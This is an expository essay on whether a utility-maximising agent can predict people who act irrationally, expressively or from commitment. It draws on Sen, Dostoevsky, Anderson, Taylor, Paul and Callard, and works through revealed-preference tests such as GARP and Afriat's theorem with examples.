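# Can a utility-maximising agent predict people who act irrationally or for non-instrumental reasons?

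## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics, and many researchers in artificial intelligence use it to describe the agents they build or expect to see. An agent that fits the theory assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility, given its beliefs. Such an agent will often need to predict people, who fit the theory poorly. They miscalculate and forget. They also do things that gain them nothing, either to express something or because acting otherwise would be incompatible with who they are. The question is whether such behaviour limits how well a utility-maximising agent can predict people, and whether more data and better models could remove that limit.

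Suppose someone offers a woman 20 dollars to sign a short note thanking a group she opposes. Signing commits her to nothing, nobody she knows will see the note, and she could use the money. She gets the same offer every week and refuses every time.

Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues (2020), in *Political Identity*, ran an experiment close to this one. In July 2013 they asked 1,152 Pakistani men to fill in a personality survey and then offered each a bonus. To collect it, a man had to tick a box thanking the funder, which for some of the men was the United States government. Among the men in that group who believed their choice was private, about a quarter turned down 100 rupees, when manual workers earned 400 to 500 rupees a day. Only about 10 per cent turned down a bonus of 500 rupees. People who refuse a small sum will often accept a larger one, so "every time" should hold for the woman only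 at 20 dollars.

### Utility and maximising

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. The numbers need not measure pleasure, money or self-interest. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, recounts how nineteenth-century economists such as Jevons put all pleasures and pains on a single psychological scale, and how economists from the 1930s on tried to remove the psychology. The statistician Leonard Savage finished that work in 1954. He proved that if a person's choices among acts meet certain conditions of consistency, some utility function and some set of probabilities will reproduce them. In this sense of the term, the theorist works out utility from the person's choices, so saying that refusing has more utility for the woman than signing only redescribes what she did.

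A utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility under a fixed utility function. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*. Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in a state, meaning its degree of belief that the state is the actual one, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An agent might carry out this sum explicitly, or it might only behave as if it did. The fixed part is U. Credences change whenever the agent learns something.

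The usual argument for expecting artificial agents to maximise expected utility starts with how an agent can be exploited. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to carrots and carrots to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with what it started with, three pennies poorer. Agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) behave as if they maximised expected utility. If breaking any of these axioms leaves an agent open to such exploitation, and if developers weed out exploitable systems, then capable systems should end up as maximisers.

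Bales rejects every step. Nobody has found a sure-loss argument for continuity, the axiom that a small enough risk of something worse is worth taking for something better. Full immunity to sure losses also takes computation, and it protects only against a narrow kind of trick. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet companies keep the practice. He thinks a weaker claim survives, that the threat of exploitation pushes advanced systems towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations they are likely to meet. The question about predicting people doesn't depend on settling this dispute, since it asks what would follow if an agent were a maximiser.

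### Motives that do not look ahead

A person has an instrumental motive when they act for the sake of what the act will bring about. Economists commonly trace the idea to Hume, who thought reason could find the means to an end but could not supply the end itself. A person has an expressive motive when they act in order to say or show something, whatever the act brings about.

Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, define an expressive benefit as a benefit of the act itself that comes from the act's meaning. They distinguish it from benefits that follow from the act and from plain enjoyment of the act, such as the taste of a favourite fruit. Their example is a person who writes to the local paper to complain, knowing that the letter will change nothing.

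They also concede that every rational act is instrumental in a very wide sense, because every rational act has some purpose. In that sense, one could call the woman's refusal a means to the end of not having thanked the group. Only the narrower sense of "instrumental" distinguishes her from someone who refuses because she hopes for 40 dollars next week.

An identity-constituting motive is a reason to act because the act is part of being, or becoming, a certain kind of person. Christine Korsgaard, the philosopher who has developed this idea most fully, defines a practical identity as "the description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living (quoted in *«Practical Identity» and Morality According to Korsgaard*). On Cummiskey's (2011) reading of her account, particular identities require particular acts, and people constitute themselves by acting from those identities.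 An identity-constituting refusal helps the woman maintain the stance that an expressive refusal shows she already has. If she signed, she would become, to some degree, a person who thanks that group for money.

Hamlin and Jennings draw the line differently, treating identity as one source of expressive benefit among several. In *Economics and Identity* (2000), Akerlof and Kranton put identity in the utility function itself, so that a person's utility depends on her own actions, other people's actions and her self-image. They use this to explain conduct that looks self-defeating from outside. Philosophers dispute whether a term in a utility function can capture what Korsgaard means by identity, or what drives Dostoevsky's Underground Man to act against his own interest just to prove himself free.

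### Three kinds of departure

The textbook utility maximiser has a stable ranking of outcomes, never makes mistakes, and values acts only for their results. People differ from this model in ways that a predictor has reason to distinguish.

Some departures are random errors, such as ticking the wrong box by accident, which don't lean in any particular direction. Modellers often describe these with Boltzmann choice, in which people take the better option more often but not always. If the woman's refusals were random errors, she would sign in some weeks, so her record of never signing is evidence against that explanation.

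A systematic error goes in the same direction each time. The woman might refuse every week because she wrongly believes that her signature would enrol her as a member. Sugden cites the best-known case, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people respond differently to the same public health policy depending on whether it is described in lives saved or lives lost. Limited time and computation can also produce regular departures from perfect rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, describe Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, in which people stop at the first option that is good enough.

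Or she might understand the offer perfectly and still refuse it, with no further aim, which is not an error. A woman who refuses because of a false belief about membership may well sign once she is told she is mistaken, while a woman who refuses on principle will hear the explanation and refuse again. A predictor that treats every forgone gain as a mistake will wrongly expect the second woman to change her mind once the offer is explained.

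Some choices do not fit these categories. Sugden imagines Jane, who must choose between a sure £10 and £15,000 if a fair coin falls heads ten times running, a chance of one in 1,024. She cannot say which she prefers. If the sure sum rises to £10.01, she still cannot say, although she would certainly take £10.01 over £10. She is not indifferent, because indifference in both comparisons would make her indifferent to the extra penny as well. Her choice may depend on chance or on the wording of the offer, but Sugden finds no false belief or logical error in it. Her desires do not settle which option she should take, though an observer could mistake her choices for errors.

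### Representation, inference and prediction

People arguing about such cases tend to treat three questions as one, though "limit" means something different in each. A limit is fundamental if more data, more computation or better models would not remove it, and practical otherwise.

**Representation** is the question of whether some utility function reproduces the woman's choices. A function reproduces them if it assigns 1 to every outcome in which she has refused and 0 to every outcome in which she has signed. Bales points out that the same device works for any behaviour, so saying only that an agent maximises expected utility predicts nothing. A fundamental limit on representation would be a pattern of choice that no utility function could reproduce, and none exists if the theorist may describe outcomes freely. Limits return when the theorist is restricted. Sugden explains, for example,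 that Savage's proof requires descriptions of outcomes to leave out the options a person passed up, which rules out "stayed silent when she could have had 20 dollars". For purchases, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) gives economists an exact test of whether a suitable function exists. A limit would be merely practical if a suitable function existed but was too long and contrived to use.

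The question of **inference** is whether an observer can work out the woman's ends from her behaviour. She might refuse because she is hostile to the group, fears that the note will leak, holds the false belief about membership, or dislikes taking money from anybody. Much of this ambiguity is practical. Bursztyn and colleagues reduced it by changing the offer. For some of the men, the funder was a Lahore university instead of the United States government, and some expected the other participants to see their choices. The limit would be fundamental if two accounts of her ends predicted the same choices under every possible offer. Her ends would then be unidentifiable, because no experiment on her choices could tell the two accounts apart.

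**Prediction** means only forecasting what she will do next. An observer who has watched her refuse ten times can forecast the eleventh refusal without any theory of her motives. If the offer rises to 2,000 dollars, or someone announces that the newspapers will print the note, her record becomes a poorer guide, because her response now depends on why she was refusing. Inferring her motives therefore becomes useful when conditions change.

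Most failures of prediction are practical and come from too few observations or from something nobody measured. A fundamental limit would be uncertainty that remained even with complete data and unlimited computation. Real chance in a person's decision would produce it, and so might the person learning of the forecast and trying to defeat it. Even then, the predictor may be able to give accurate probabilities, which are all that a maximiser needs from a forecast. If someone decides by tossing a fair coin, nobody can predict the outcome, but a forecast of one half is as good as a forecast can be.

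### The predictor's objective and its model of the person

Suppose a campaign office uses a program to decide whether to post the offer to the woman. A signed note is worth 50 dollars to the office, the office pays the 20 dollars only if she signs, and each letter costs 2 dollars. If utility is counted in dollars and *p* is the probability that she would sign, posting the letter is worth 30*p* − 2 on average and not posting it is worth 0. The program should therefore post the letter whenever *p* is above 1/15, or about 0.07. A program that models her as someone who takes free money puts *p* near 1 and posts the letter. One that has counted her refusals might put *p* at 0.02, calculate an expected loss of 1.40 dollars, and not post it.

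Both programs maximise the same utility function, but they act differently because their credences differ. In the formula, U represents the predictor's objective and Cr represents its model of the person, and U does not determine Cr. The value of *p* could come from a theory that the woman is herself a maximiser, or equally from a tally of past refusals, a psychological account of pride, or a statistical model that doesn't represent motives.

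An agent can maximise expected utility without assuming that other people do. The argument that it must mispredict people who don't maximise needs the extra premise that a maximiser has to model others on itself. That premise most likely comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, where it is a standard assumption. Sugden lists what game theorists normally assume: the players know the game and can work out whatever follows from its description; each of them maximises expected utility; and all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The assumption that the other players maximise, and that everybody knows it, is a further claim about the world, separate from the claim that a given player does.

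Kadane and Larkey (1983), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, stressed the difference between how a player ought to choose and how players in fact behave. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) summarises their position as holding that a player should maximise expected utility given her probabilities for the others' moves, that no norm of rationality tells her what those probabilities should be, and that whether the others are rational is an empirical question. A published reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objects that this ignores valuable information, namely that the players are rational and expect one another to be. The objection is reasonable when that information is true. But it treats the other players' rationality as evidence to be weighed with the rest, which is consistent with Kadane and Larkey's main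 point. The information would also help little in the woman's case, because even if she is perfectly coherent, *p* will still depend on what she cares about.

Assuming full rationality does not always yield a forecast either. In Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. Sugden shows that if a player knows only that both are rational and know it, an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs can justify either pick, and the player has no reason to expect the opponent to choose one over the other. The opponent's past picks might give a better forecast.

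Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that designers need machines that do not assume others are perfectly rational. They report that methods already exist for modelling an opponent from its behaviour, but that these often rest on restrictive assumptions and need some prior knowledge of the opponent.

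## Philosophical arguments that some motives are not utility

Economists usually model people with a utility function, which ranks outcomes, though a predictor could use other models. Dostoevsky and several later philosophers have argued that some human motives are not preferences among outcomes. Most of them wanted to correct economists' account of why people act. Dostoevsky's Underground Man and Charles Taylor also drew conclusions about prediction, but a claim about motives is not enough to support those conclusions.

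### Dostoevsky's Underground Man

In the 1860s the Russian radical Nikolai Chernyshevsky defended rational egoism, the doctrine that people always pursue what they take to be their own interest. He thought people who understood their true interests would also benefit everybody else, and that science could discover what those interests were. Dostoevsky replied in the novel *Notes from Underground* (1864). Its narrator, whom critics call the Underground Man, is a spiteful recluse in St Petersburg. He complains that such a science would teach a man that he is only "a kind of piano key or an organ stop", in the translation that *Russian thought lecture 5* quotes.

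1. If people always followed their interests, anyone who knew the laws of human nature could calculate what they would do.
2. People have one interest that outranks all the others, which is to show that their will is their own.
3. A person who hears that someone can calculate his acts will therefore do something harmful or stupid, to show that he is not a piano key.
4. So nobody will succeed in calculating what people do.

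Premises 2 and 3, which concern motive, are plausible in a modest form, since most people have at some time refused good advice because someone pressed it on them. The obvious reply is that the Underground Man himself calls free will "the most advantageous advantage", and if it is an advantage, a theorist can include it in the utility function with other advantages.

James Scanlan tries to block this move in a 1999 study of the novel, which Hannon quotes in *An Analysis of Freedom and Rational Egoism in Notes From Underground*. On his reading, freedom can have no relative weight in a list of advantages, because people will pursue it however much they lose of the others. But a utility function can represent this absolute priority if the value of the other goods has a ceiling. Suppose that everything else a man cares about adds up to a score between 0 and 100, and that an act of defiance adds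 101. Every defiant act then ranks above every compliant one, and among defiant acts he still picks the least damaging. Absolute priority also looks false, because a man who had it would defy at every opportunity, and Hannon notes that Dostoevsky didn't claim people must be irrational all the time.

The step to the conclusion about prediction is even weaker. Premise 1 is that egoists would be calculable, and it doesn't follow that other people are not calculable. Premise 1 is also doubtful, since two perfectly rational players of Matching Pennies cannot work out each other's moves.

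The best reply is in the novel itself. In its second half, the Underground Man recalls how, twenty years earlier, he forced himself on old schoolmates who disliked him, and at dinner paced the room from eight until eleven to show them that he could do without them. When Liza, a prostitute, offered him a chance of happiness, he drove her away. *Russian thought lecture 5* concludes that his self-damaging acts have become necessary and so show his lack of freedom. A reader who has understood his spite can predict that he will reject Liza. Chernyshevsky's science would have predicted wrongly, but only because it left out spite.

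His defiance also depends on having something to defy. He wants his schoolmates to notice that he is ignoring them, and premise 3 applies only to someone who has heard that he is calculable. If a predictor keeps its forecast to itself, he has no specific forecast to defy. Whether any forecast can stay correct after it is announced to a person determined to falsify it is a question of logic that his longing for freedom doesn't settle.

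A novel can't show how many people resemble him. The lecture points out that he has cut himself off from other people and may not understand them, which makes him an unreliable source for a theory of human nature.

### Sen on commitment

In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) argues that economic models often portray people as self-seeking partly because of how economists define utility. If they infer a person's utility from her choices, then an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility, provided each chooses consistently. Sen calls this an "enchanted world of definitions". He grants that the consistency requirement has real content, because people can violate it, but it is hard to test in daily life. Someone who picks one dish today and another tomorrow may be inconsistent, may like variety, or may have changed her tastes.

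Sen then separates two ways of caring about other people. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and you act for that reason, you act from sympathy. If the knowledge leaves you no worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you act from commitment. Unlike commitment, sympathy fits easily into the usual theory, since another person's suffering lowers your own welfare and you act to raise it again.

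1. Economists commonly use a single ranking both to explain what a person chooses and to measure how well off she is.
2. A person who acts from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her.
3. People often act from commitment.
4. So a single ranking cannot do both jobs.

*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, lists examples that support premise 3: collective action, religious sacrifice, telling the truth and working to the limit of one's abilities. Premise 2 needs qualifying. In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) argues that the person's reason for acting distinguishes sympathy from commitment, whatever welfare she expects. A committed act can therefore happen to benefit the person who does it. The conclusion still holds, because it requires only that some committed acts do not.

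The woman who refuses 20 dollars could have either motive. Signing might upset her by making her think all day about the people the group has harmed, or it might cause her no distress and she refuses because she thinks it is wrong. Her weekly refusals look the same in both cases. Now suppose the money comes with a harmless pill that erases all memory of having signed. The pill removes her reason to refuse if she was only avoiding distress, but not if she thinks signing is wrong.

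Sen held that merely observing actual choices cannot provide evidence of commitment, which must come from other sources, including introspection and discussion. He is right if all we have is a record of refusals. The pill example suggests that his claim is too strong if it covers every choice we could offer her, though in practice asking her would be much easier. Either way, the difficulty is in inferring her motive, not in predicting next week's refusal.

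Sen's remedy was to give people more than one preference ranking and let them rank those rankings. For example, a person may like lamb better than vegetables and yet wish that she didn't. *Amartya Sen's commitments* notes that such a wish can affect behaviour, so that she orders the vegetables even though she still likes lamb better. The commentary also concedes that nobody has a good theory of how principles, identities, solidarity, fairness and self-interest combine into a particular decision. The lack of such a theory makes these decisions hard to predict in practice, but it doesn't make them unpredictable in principle.

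### Pettit's and Hausman's replies

Some theorists reply to Sen that economists' rationality never involved self-interest and requires only consistent preferences (*Identity Commitment and Morality*, 2016). The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the most developed version of this reply. According to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005), he accepts that economists have neglected commitment but denies that rational choice theory has no room for it. He proposes to use "preference" only for a person's ranking of her options, all things considered, including her commitments. If the woman ranks refusing above signing because she thinks signing is wrong, she prefers to refuse and acts on that preference.

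Hausman's reply works as an account of choice, so economists can keep the utility function. But once a preference takes in everything the person considers, satisfying it is no longer the same as being better off. Economists therefore have to stop inferring welfare from the utility function, which Sen would be glad to see.

Sen later made a more radical claim. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he argues that a person can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. In an example from *The Idea of Justice* (2009), a passenger in a window seat lowers the blind because the man beside him wants to see his screen and play a computer game. The passenger would like the sunshine and thinks the game is silly, and he has not adopted the man's enjoyment of it as a goal of his own.

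Philip Pettit, another philosopher in the symposium, thinks this goes too far. He accepts that commitments can modify a person's goals but not that they can displace them, because to act intentionally just is to act on some goal one has. On this view, the passenger has the goal of being considerate. According to Peter and Schmid, Pettit also distinguishes "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. This probably means that a person can want something, in that they are disposed to bring it about, without feeling any desire for it.

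In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If a commitment moves the passenger from outside, lowering the blind does not express his agency, but if it moves him from inside, it is one of his goals rather than something that displaces them. She believes a broader theory of agency escapes the dilemma. Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen differently, by suggesting that the goals belong to a group. Someone who helps carry a piano upstairs acts on "our" goal, and it would be odd to insist that the goal must be privately his.

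Pettit's position is more convincing for individual action, though partly because he uses "goal" so broadly that almost any intentional act has one. The dispute matters less for prediction than for a theory of agency. A forecaster can learn that passengers usually lower the blind when a neighbour asks politely, and do so less often when the neighbour is rude, without deciding whose goal the passengers serve.

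### Acting for what an act expresses

Sen's committed person usually still wants to achieve something, such as an end to torture. Expressive acts are harder to explain with a theory based on outcomes, because the person acting may expect to achieve nothing.

The economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap uses "expressive rationality" to mean people's concern to make sense of what they do and to think well of themselves for it. In his 2001 essay *Expressive Rationality: Is Self-Worth Just Another Kind of Preference?*, he argues that self-worth is not just another preference. Self-worth needs a justification that a preference for tea over coffee does not, because a person who thinks well of herself is judging herself by a standard, and she can't make the standard a good one merely by wanting it to be. She gets such standards largely from beliefs she shares with other people.

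An economist could reply as Akerlof and Kranton do, by adding self-image to the utility function. This can reproduce people's choices while their standards stay the same, but it won't predict what happens when those standards change. When respectable opinion turned against duelling, men who had once fought to keep their self-respect still wanted it, but could now keep it by declining. Predictions based only on how much each man was willing to risk in a duel would have been wrong, while predictions based on what his circle respected might have been right. Hargreaves Heap's point is therefore useful for deciding which facts to track when predicting behaviour.

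Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value persons and things first, and value states of affairs only because of the persons and things in them. She holds that rational action adequately expresses those ways of valuing, and concludes that maximising the value of outcomes is the wrong account of rational choice. For example, a man may sit with a dying friend who no longer recognises him simply because she is his friend, without thinking that his visit makes the world better.

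The standard answer is to include the act in the description of the outcome, so that "the friend died and he was with her" ranks above "the friend died and he stayed at home". This description is accurate and will reproduce his choice. Anderson can reasonably object that it reverses the order of explanation, since he prefers that outcome only because he cares about his friend. Anderson's account of his reasons seems better.

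Someone who acts to express grief or respect is easier to predict, because whether an act adequately expresses either one depends on conventions that everyone in a community can observe. People who want others to understand them have to use signs that others know. Mourners wear black in some places and white in others, and someone who knows the local custom can predict the colour without knowing what the mourners feel.

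Rosalind Hursthouse's *Arational Actions* (1991) argues against a theory held by many philosophers of action, that every intentional act comes from a desire for something and a belief that the act will achieve it. Her counterexamples include jumping for joy, kicking a door that won't open, and a woman who, in a fit of hatred, scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her enemy. The woman doesn't believe that scratching the picture will hurt anyone. Hursthouse calls an action arational if it is intentional, the agent did not do it for a reason, and she would not have done it without the emotion that gripped her.

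A defender of that theory can truthfully say that the woman wanted to scratch the picture and believed she was scratching it, but this explains almost nothing, because the same kind of explanation would fit if she had watered a plant instead. Christopher Bennett gives a better answer in *The Problem of Expressive Action* (2021). He argues that expressive acts do have reasons, which lie in how well the act captures the situation as it appears to someone feeling the emotion. Scratching out the eyes fits hatred in a way that watering a plant doesn't. If he is right, these acts are intelligible even though nobody performs them as a means to anything, and Hursthouse's label is too strong.

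An observer could use either account to predict behaviour. On Hursthouse's account, the emotion has to be present, so someone who can see that the woman is furious has reason to expect an outburst. Bennett's account also narrows the range of likely outbursts. The observer couldn't use either account to tell in advance that her target would be the photograph rather than the letters in the same drawer, and perhaps no account would allow that, but the observer could still assign a sensible probability to each.

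### Selves that redefine themselves

Charles Taylor argued in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) that human motives are not stable enough for what he called hard prediction. He reasoned that nobody can shield human affairs from outside interference as an experimenter shields a physical system, and that interpretations of what people mean cannot be as exact as measurements. He thought the most fundamental reason was that human beings are self-defining animals.

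1. What a person is depends partly on how she understands herself.
2. People sometimes come to understand themselves through concepts that nobody had before.
3. A forecaster can only use concepts that already exist.
4. So a forecaster cannot say in advance what such people will be or do.

Nobody in 1200 could have predicted, even with more data from the time, that a descendant would become a conscientious objector to military conscription, because they would have lacked the idea. The argument is strong for long stretches of history.

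The argument is much weaker when applied to the next choice of a particular person. Most decisions do not depend on a new concept, and even when one does, a forecaster may be able to describe the behaviour in older, less precise words. The prediction "He will refuse to fight" would have made sense in 1200, and it would have been true of the conscientious objector. The forecaster would not have understood the point of the refusal, but that matters more to a historian than to an army recruiter. Premise 3 also depends on the forecaster being unable to invent the concept first. Taylor has reason to think such invention is rare, since anyone who could fully predict a new concept would already have it, but a forecaster could still have the concept before others do.

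### Choices that change what a person values

L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard discuss a smaller kind of change, within one life and with familiar concepts. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. Her imaginary example is an offer to become a vampire, and her main real one is having a first child. Maximising expected utility requires assigning a value to each outcome. Paul argues that you cannot do this for being a parent by imagining it, because you do not yet know what it will be like for you. It is also unclear whether your present preferences should count or the ones parenthood would give you.

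One reply to Paul is that people deciding whether to have children could consult those who have had them. Paul answers that we expect such a choice to reflect our own view of our future, and it wouldn't if we relied on averages to decide. Her answer has some force for the person choosing, but none for an observer, who isn't choosing their own future and so can use the averages.

Callard objects to treating such changes as single choices. In *Aspiration* (2018) she describes people who work gradually towards a value that they do not yet fully have. For example, a student who is bored by classical music enrols in a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love it. Her existing tastes give her no reason to attend, and she cannot act on a love of music that she does not yet have. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because they rest on a partial grasp of a value and the expectation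 of grasping it better. So neither the student's old ends nor her new ones explain what she does during the change.

A fixed list of the student's ends will therefore fail. If a predictor assumes that her tastes in September will hold in June, it will forecast that she spends her evenings elsewhere, and it may be wrong. But a predictor can include the change in its model. Let *w* stand for what she values at the end of the course and *a* for something she might then do. The forecast is

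P(*a*) = Σ P(*a* | *w*) · P(*w* | *h*)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *w*, and *h* is everything the predictor knows of her history, including the fact that she enrolled. Suppose that 60 per cent of students like her come to love the music, that those who do accept a spare concert ticket 80 per cent of the time, and that the others accept one 10 per cent of the time. The probability that she will accept is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.52. If she starts practising the piano unprompted in November, the predictor should raise it. Throughout, the predictor's own objective stays as it was. Only its beliefs about her have changed.

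The predictor can make this calculation without knowing what loving music is like or sharing the student's half-formed view of it, but it has to get the 60 per cent figure from other people who went through something similar, or from a theory of how tastes develop that holds for new cases. Such evidence exists for music students and new parents. For the first people ever to undergo some change, there may be no group to compare them with, so a milder form of Taylor's worry still applies. The predictor can then spread its probabilities widely, which reflects its uncertainty but may not be much use.

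### From a motive to a forecast

A model that assumes everyone seeks their own welfare will repeatedly mispredict Sen's committed person, Anderson's visitor and the woman who won't sign, and its errors will be in the same direction. Redescribing the outcomes makes the model fit past choices, but doesn't by itself show which features of an act will matter next time. A predictor still has to find out what the person is committed to and what her acts mean to her.

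The existence of such motives would imply a fundamental limit on prediction only if they left no pattern in what people do. Sen, Anderson, Hargreaves Heap and Callard do not need that premise, and their examples count against it. A person with a firm principle is often easier to predict than one who weighs the money afresh each week. Taylor's argument does concern prediction, but it applies mainly to conduct that is far in the future and involves new concepts. The Underground Man's argument depends on people hearing the forecast and caring enough to prove it wrong, and only evidence about actual people could show how often they do either.

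## What a utility function can and cannot represent

The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), the economists' test for purchases, works only if they restrict the form of the utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant function, which gives every bundle of goods the same number, fits any purchases, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy any of them. Economists usually rule this out by requiring the function to be increasing, so that a bundle with more of some goods and no less of any other gets a higher number.

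### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The data are a list of shopping trips. On trip *t* the shopper faces prices *p*ₜ and buys the bundle *x*ₜ, so she spends *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ, the sum of each price times the quantity she bought. If another bundle would have cost no more at those prices, she has revealed that she likes *x*ₜ at least as much. If it would have cost less, she has revealed that she likes *x*ₜ more, since she could have bought the other bundle and spent the change on extra goods.

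Her purchases satisfy GARP if these comparisons never form a circle that includes a strict one. Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because a circle of that kind would give some bundle more utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. For any finite list of purchases, these statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers *λ*ₜ, one of each per trip, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of trips *s* and *t*.
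- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best that the shopper could afford.

The inequalities in the middle are the Afriat inequalities. Here *u*ₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle bought on trip *t*, and *λ*ₜ as the value of a little more money on that trip. A computer can solve the inequalities quickly, and any solution directly gives a utility function, in which the utility of a bundle *x* is the smallest value of *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) over all trips.

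Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. On Monday a bag of rice costs 1 and a bag of beans costs 2, and she buys 2 of rice and 4 of beans. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round, and she buys 4 of rice and 2 of beans. She spends 10 each day. But Tuesday's bundle would have cost 8 on Monday, and Monday's bundle would have cost 8 on Tuesday, so she has revealed that she likes each more than the other. The Afriat inequalities become

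*u*(Tue) ≤ *u*(Mon) − 2*λ*(Mon) and *u*(Mon) ≤ *u*(Tue) − 2*λ*(Tue).

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*(Mon) + *λ*(Tue)), which is impossible because both *λ*s are positive. No increasing utility function fits what she did.

Now suppose she buys more of whatever is cheap: 6 of rice and 2 of beans on Monday, and 2 of rice and 6 of beans on Tuesday. She still spends 10 each day, but the other day's bundle would have cost 14. GARP holds, and the inequalities have a solution with both *u*s equal to 0 and both *λ*s equal to 1. They also have solutions in which *u*(Mon) is 1 and *u*(Tue) is 0, or the reverse, so an observer can't tell which bundle she likes better. Andrews (2026) points out more generally in *Revealed Rationality* that many utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices.

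GARP still supports a forecast. Suppose that on Wednesday both goods cost 1 and she has 8 to spend, exactly enough for either of her earlier bundles. If she bought 7 bags of rice and 1 of beans, she would be choosing that bundle over Monday's, even though she passed it over on Monday, when it would have cost only 9. Buying more than 6 bags of rice always creates this contradiction, and buying fewer than 2 contradicts Tuesday's choice. So if she has any increasing utility function, and it stays the same, she will buy between 2 and 6 bags of rice. This forecast could turn out wrong, but a narrower one would need more information about her tastes.

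### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

People often fail the exact test, some only slightly. Varian, in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, argued that economists need a way to measure "almost optimizing behavior". The usual measure is Afriat's efficiency index, which uses a number *e* between 0 and 1. A bundle counts as one the shopper turned down only if it would have cost at most *e* times what she spent. Lowering *e* discards comparisons, and the index is how high *e* can go before a violation appears.

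In the inconsistent version of the example, she spent 10 on each day, when the other bundle would have cost 8. With *e* at 0.9, the cut-off is 9, so the other bundle still counts as strictly cheaper on both days and the violation remains. With *e* at 0.8, the cut-off is exactly 8, neither comparison is strict, and the violation disappears. The violation remains for any *e* above 0.8, so her index is 0.8. A common reading is that she wastes up to a fifth of her money. Dziewulski and colleagues mention another reading, that people cannot tell apart bundles close in value.

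The index can give a perfect score of 1 to a shopper who violates GARP. Suppose that on Tuesday she had bought 4 bags of rice and 3 of beans. On Monday that bundle would have cost 10, the same as the one she bought. On Tuesday she would have paid 11 for it when she could have had Monday's bundle for 8. These choices violate GARP, but for any *e* below 1, Monday's comparison no longer counts, so the index is still 1. Andrews, who proposes using such tests on AI models, proves that ties like this have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and some other conditions hold. An alternative is to measure how much money a trader could take from the shopper. In the original example, a trader could buy each bundle on the day it costs 8 and sell it to her on the day she pays 10, making 4 in all. Such measures detect every violation, but they can jump when her purchases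 change only slightly.

Utility theory may still help predict a person who fails GARP. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) used data from an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among investment portfolios, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev gave Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon, extra training on simulated consumers. The simulation drew each consumer's purchases at random and kept only those consistent with the earlier ones. The model never trained on the real people, but forecast their later choices after being given their first 35. The extra training cut its error by 31 per cent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 per cent over the next five to fifteen.

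Training the model on simulated consumers who were perfect maximisers improved its forecasts of real people, most of whom were not perfect maximisers. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from consistency, because the simulated consumers also spent exactly their budget and faced prices like those in the experiment.

### The last apple

The test assumes that a bag of rice is the same good on Monday and Tuesday. Outside shopping, though, what an option is can depend on what else is available. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. She would have taken the apple if there had been another. No ranking of "nothing", "this apple" and "that apple" can reproduce both choices, because the first puts "nothing" above "this apple" and the second puts "this apple" above "nothing".

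Sen concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can say whether the guest is consistent without knowing something about her aims, values or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which a man would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. He stays at home because he has learned something about his host from the extra option, not out of politeness.

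The obvious fix is to describe the options more fully. If taking an apple when another is left has a utility of 1, taking nothing has 0 and taking the last apple has −1, the guest maximises utility in both cases. Sen calls these fuller descriptions "comprehensive outcomes". Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that a comprehensive outcome includes the process by which a result came about, while a "culmination outcome" is the result alone.

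The repair removes some of the theory's content. If the description of every option includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus, so no two choices can contradict each other. For example, a guest who took apples only from baskets holding a prime number of them would count as consistent.

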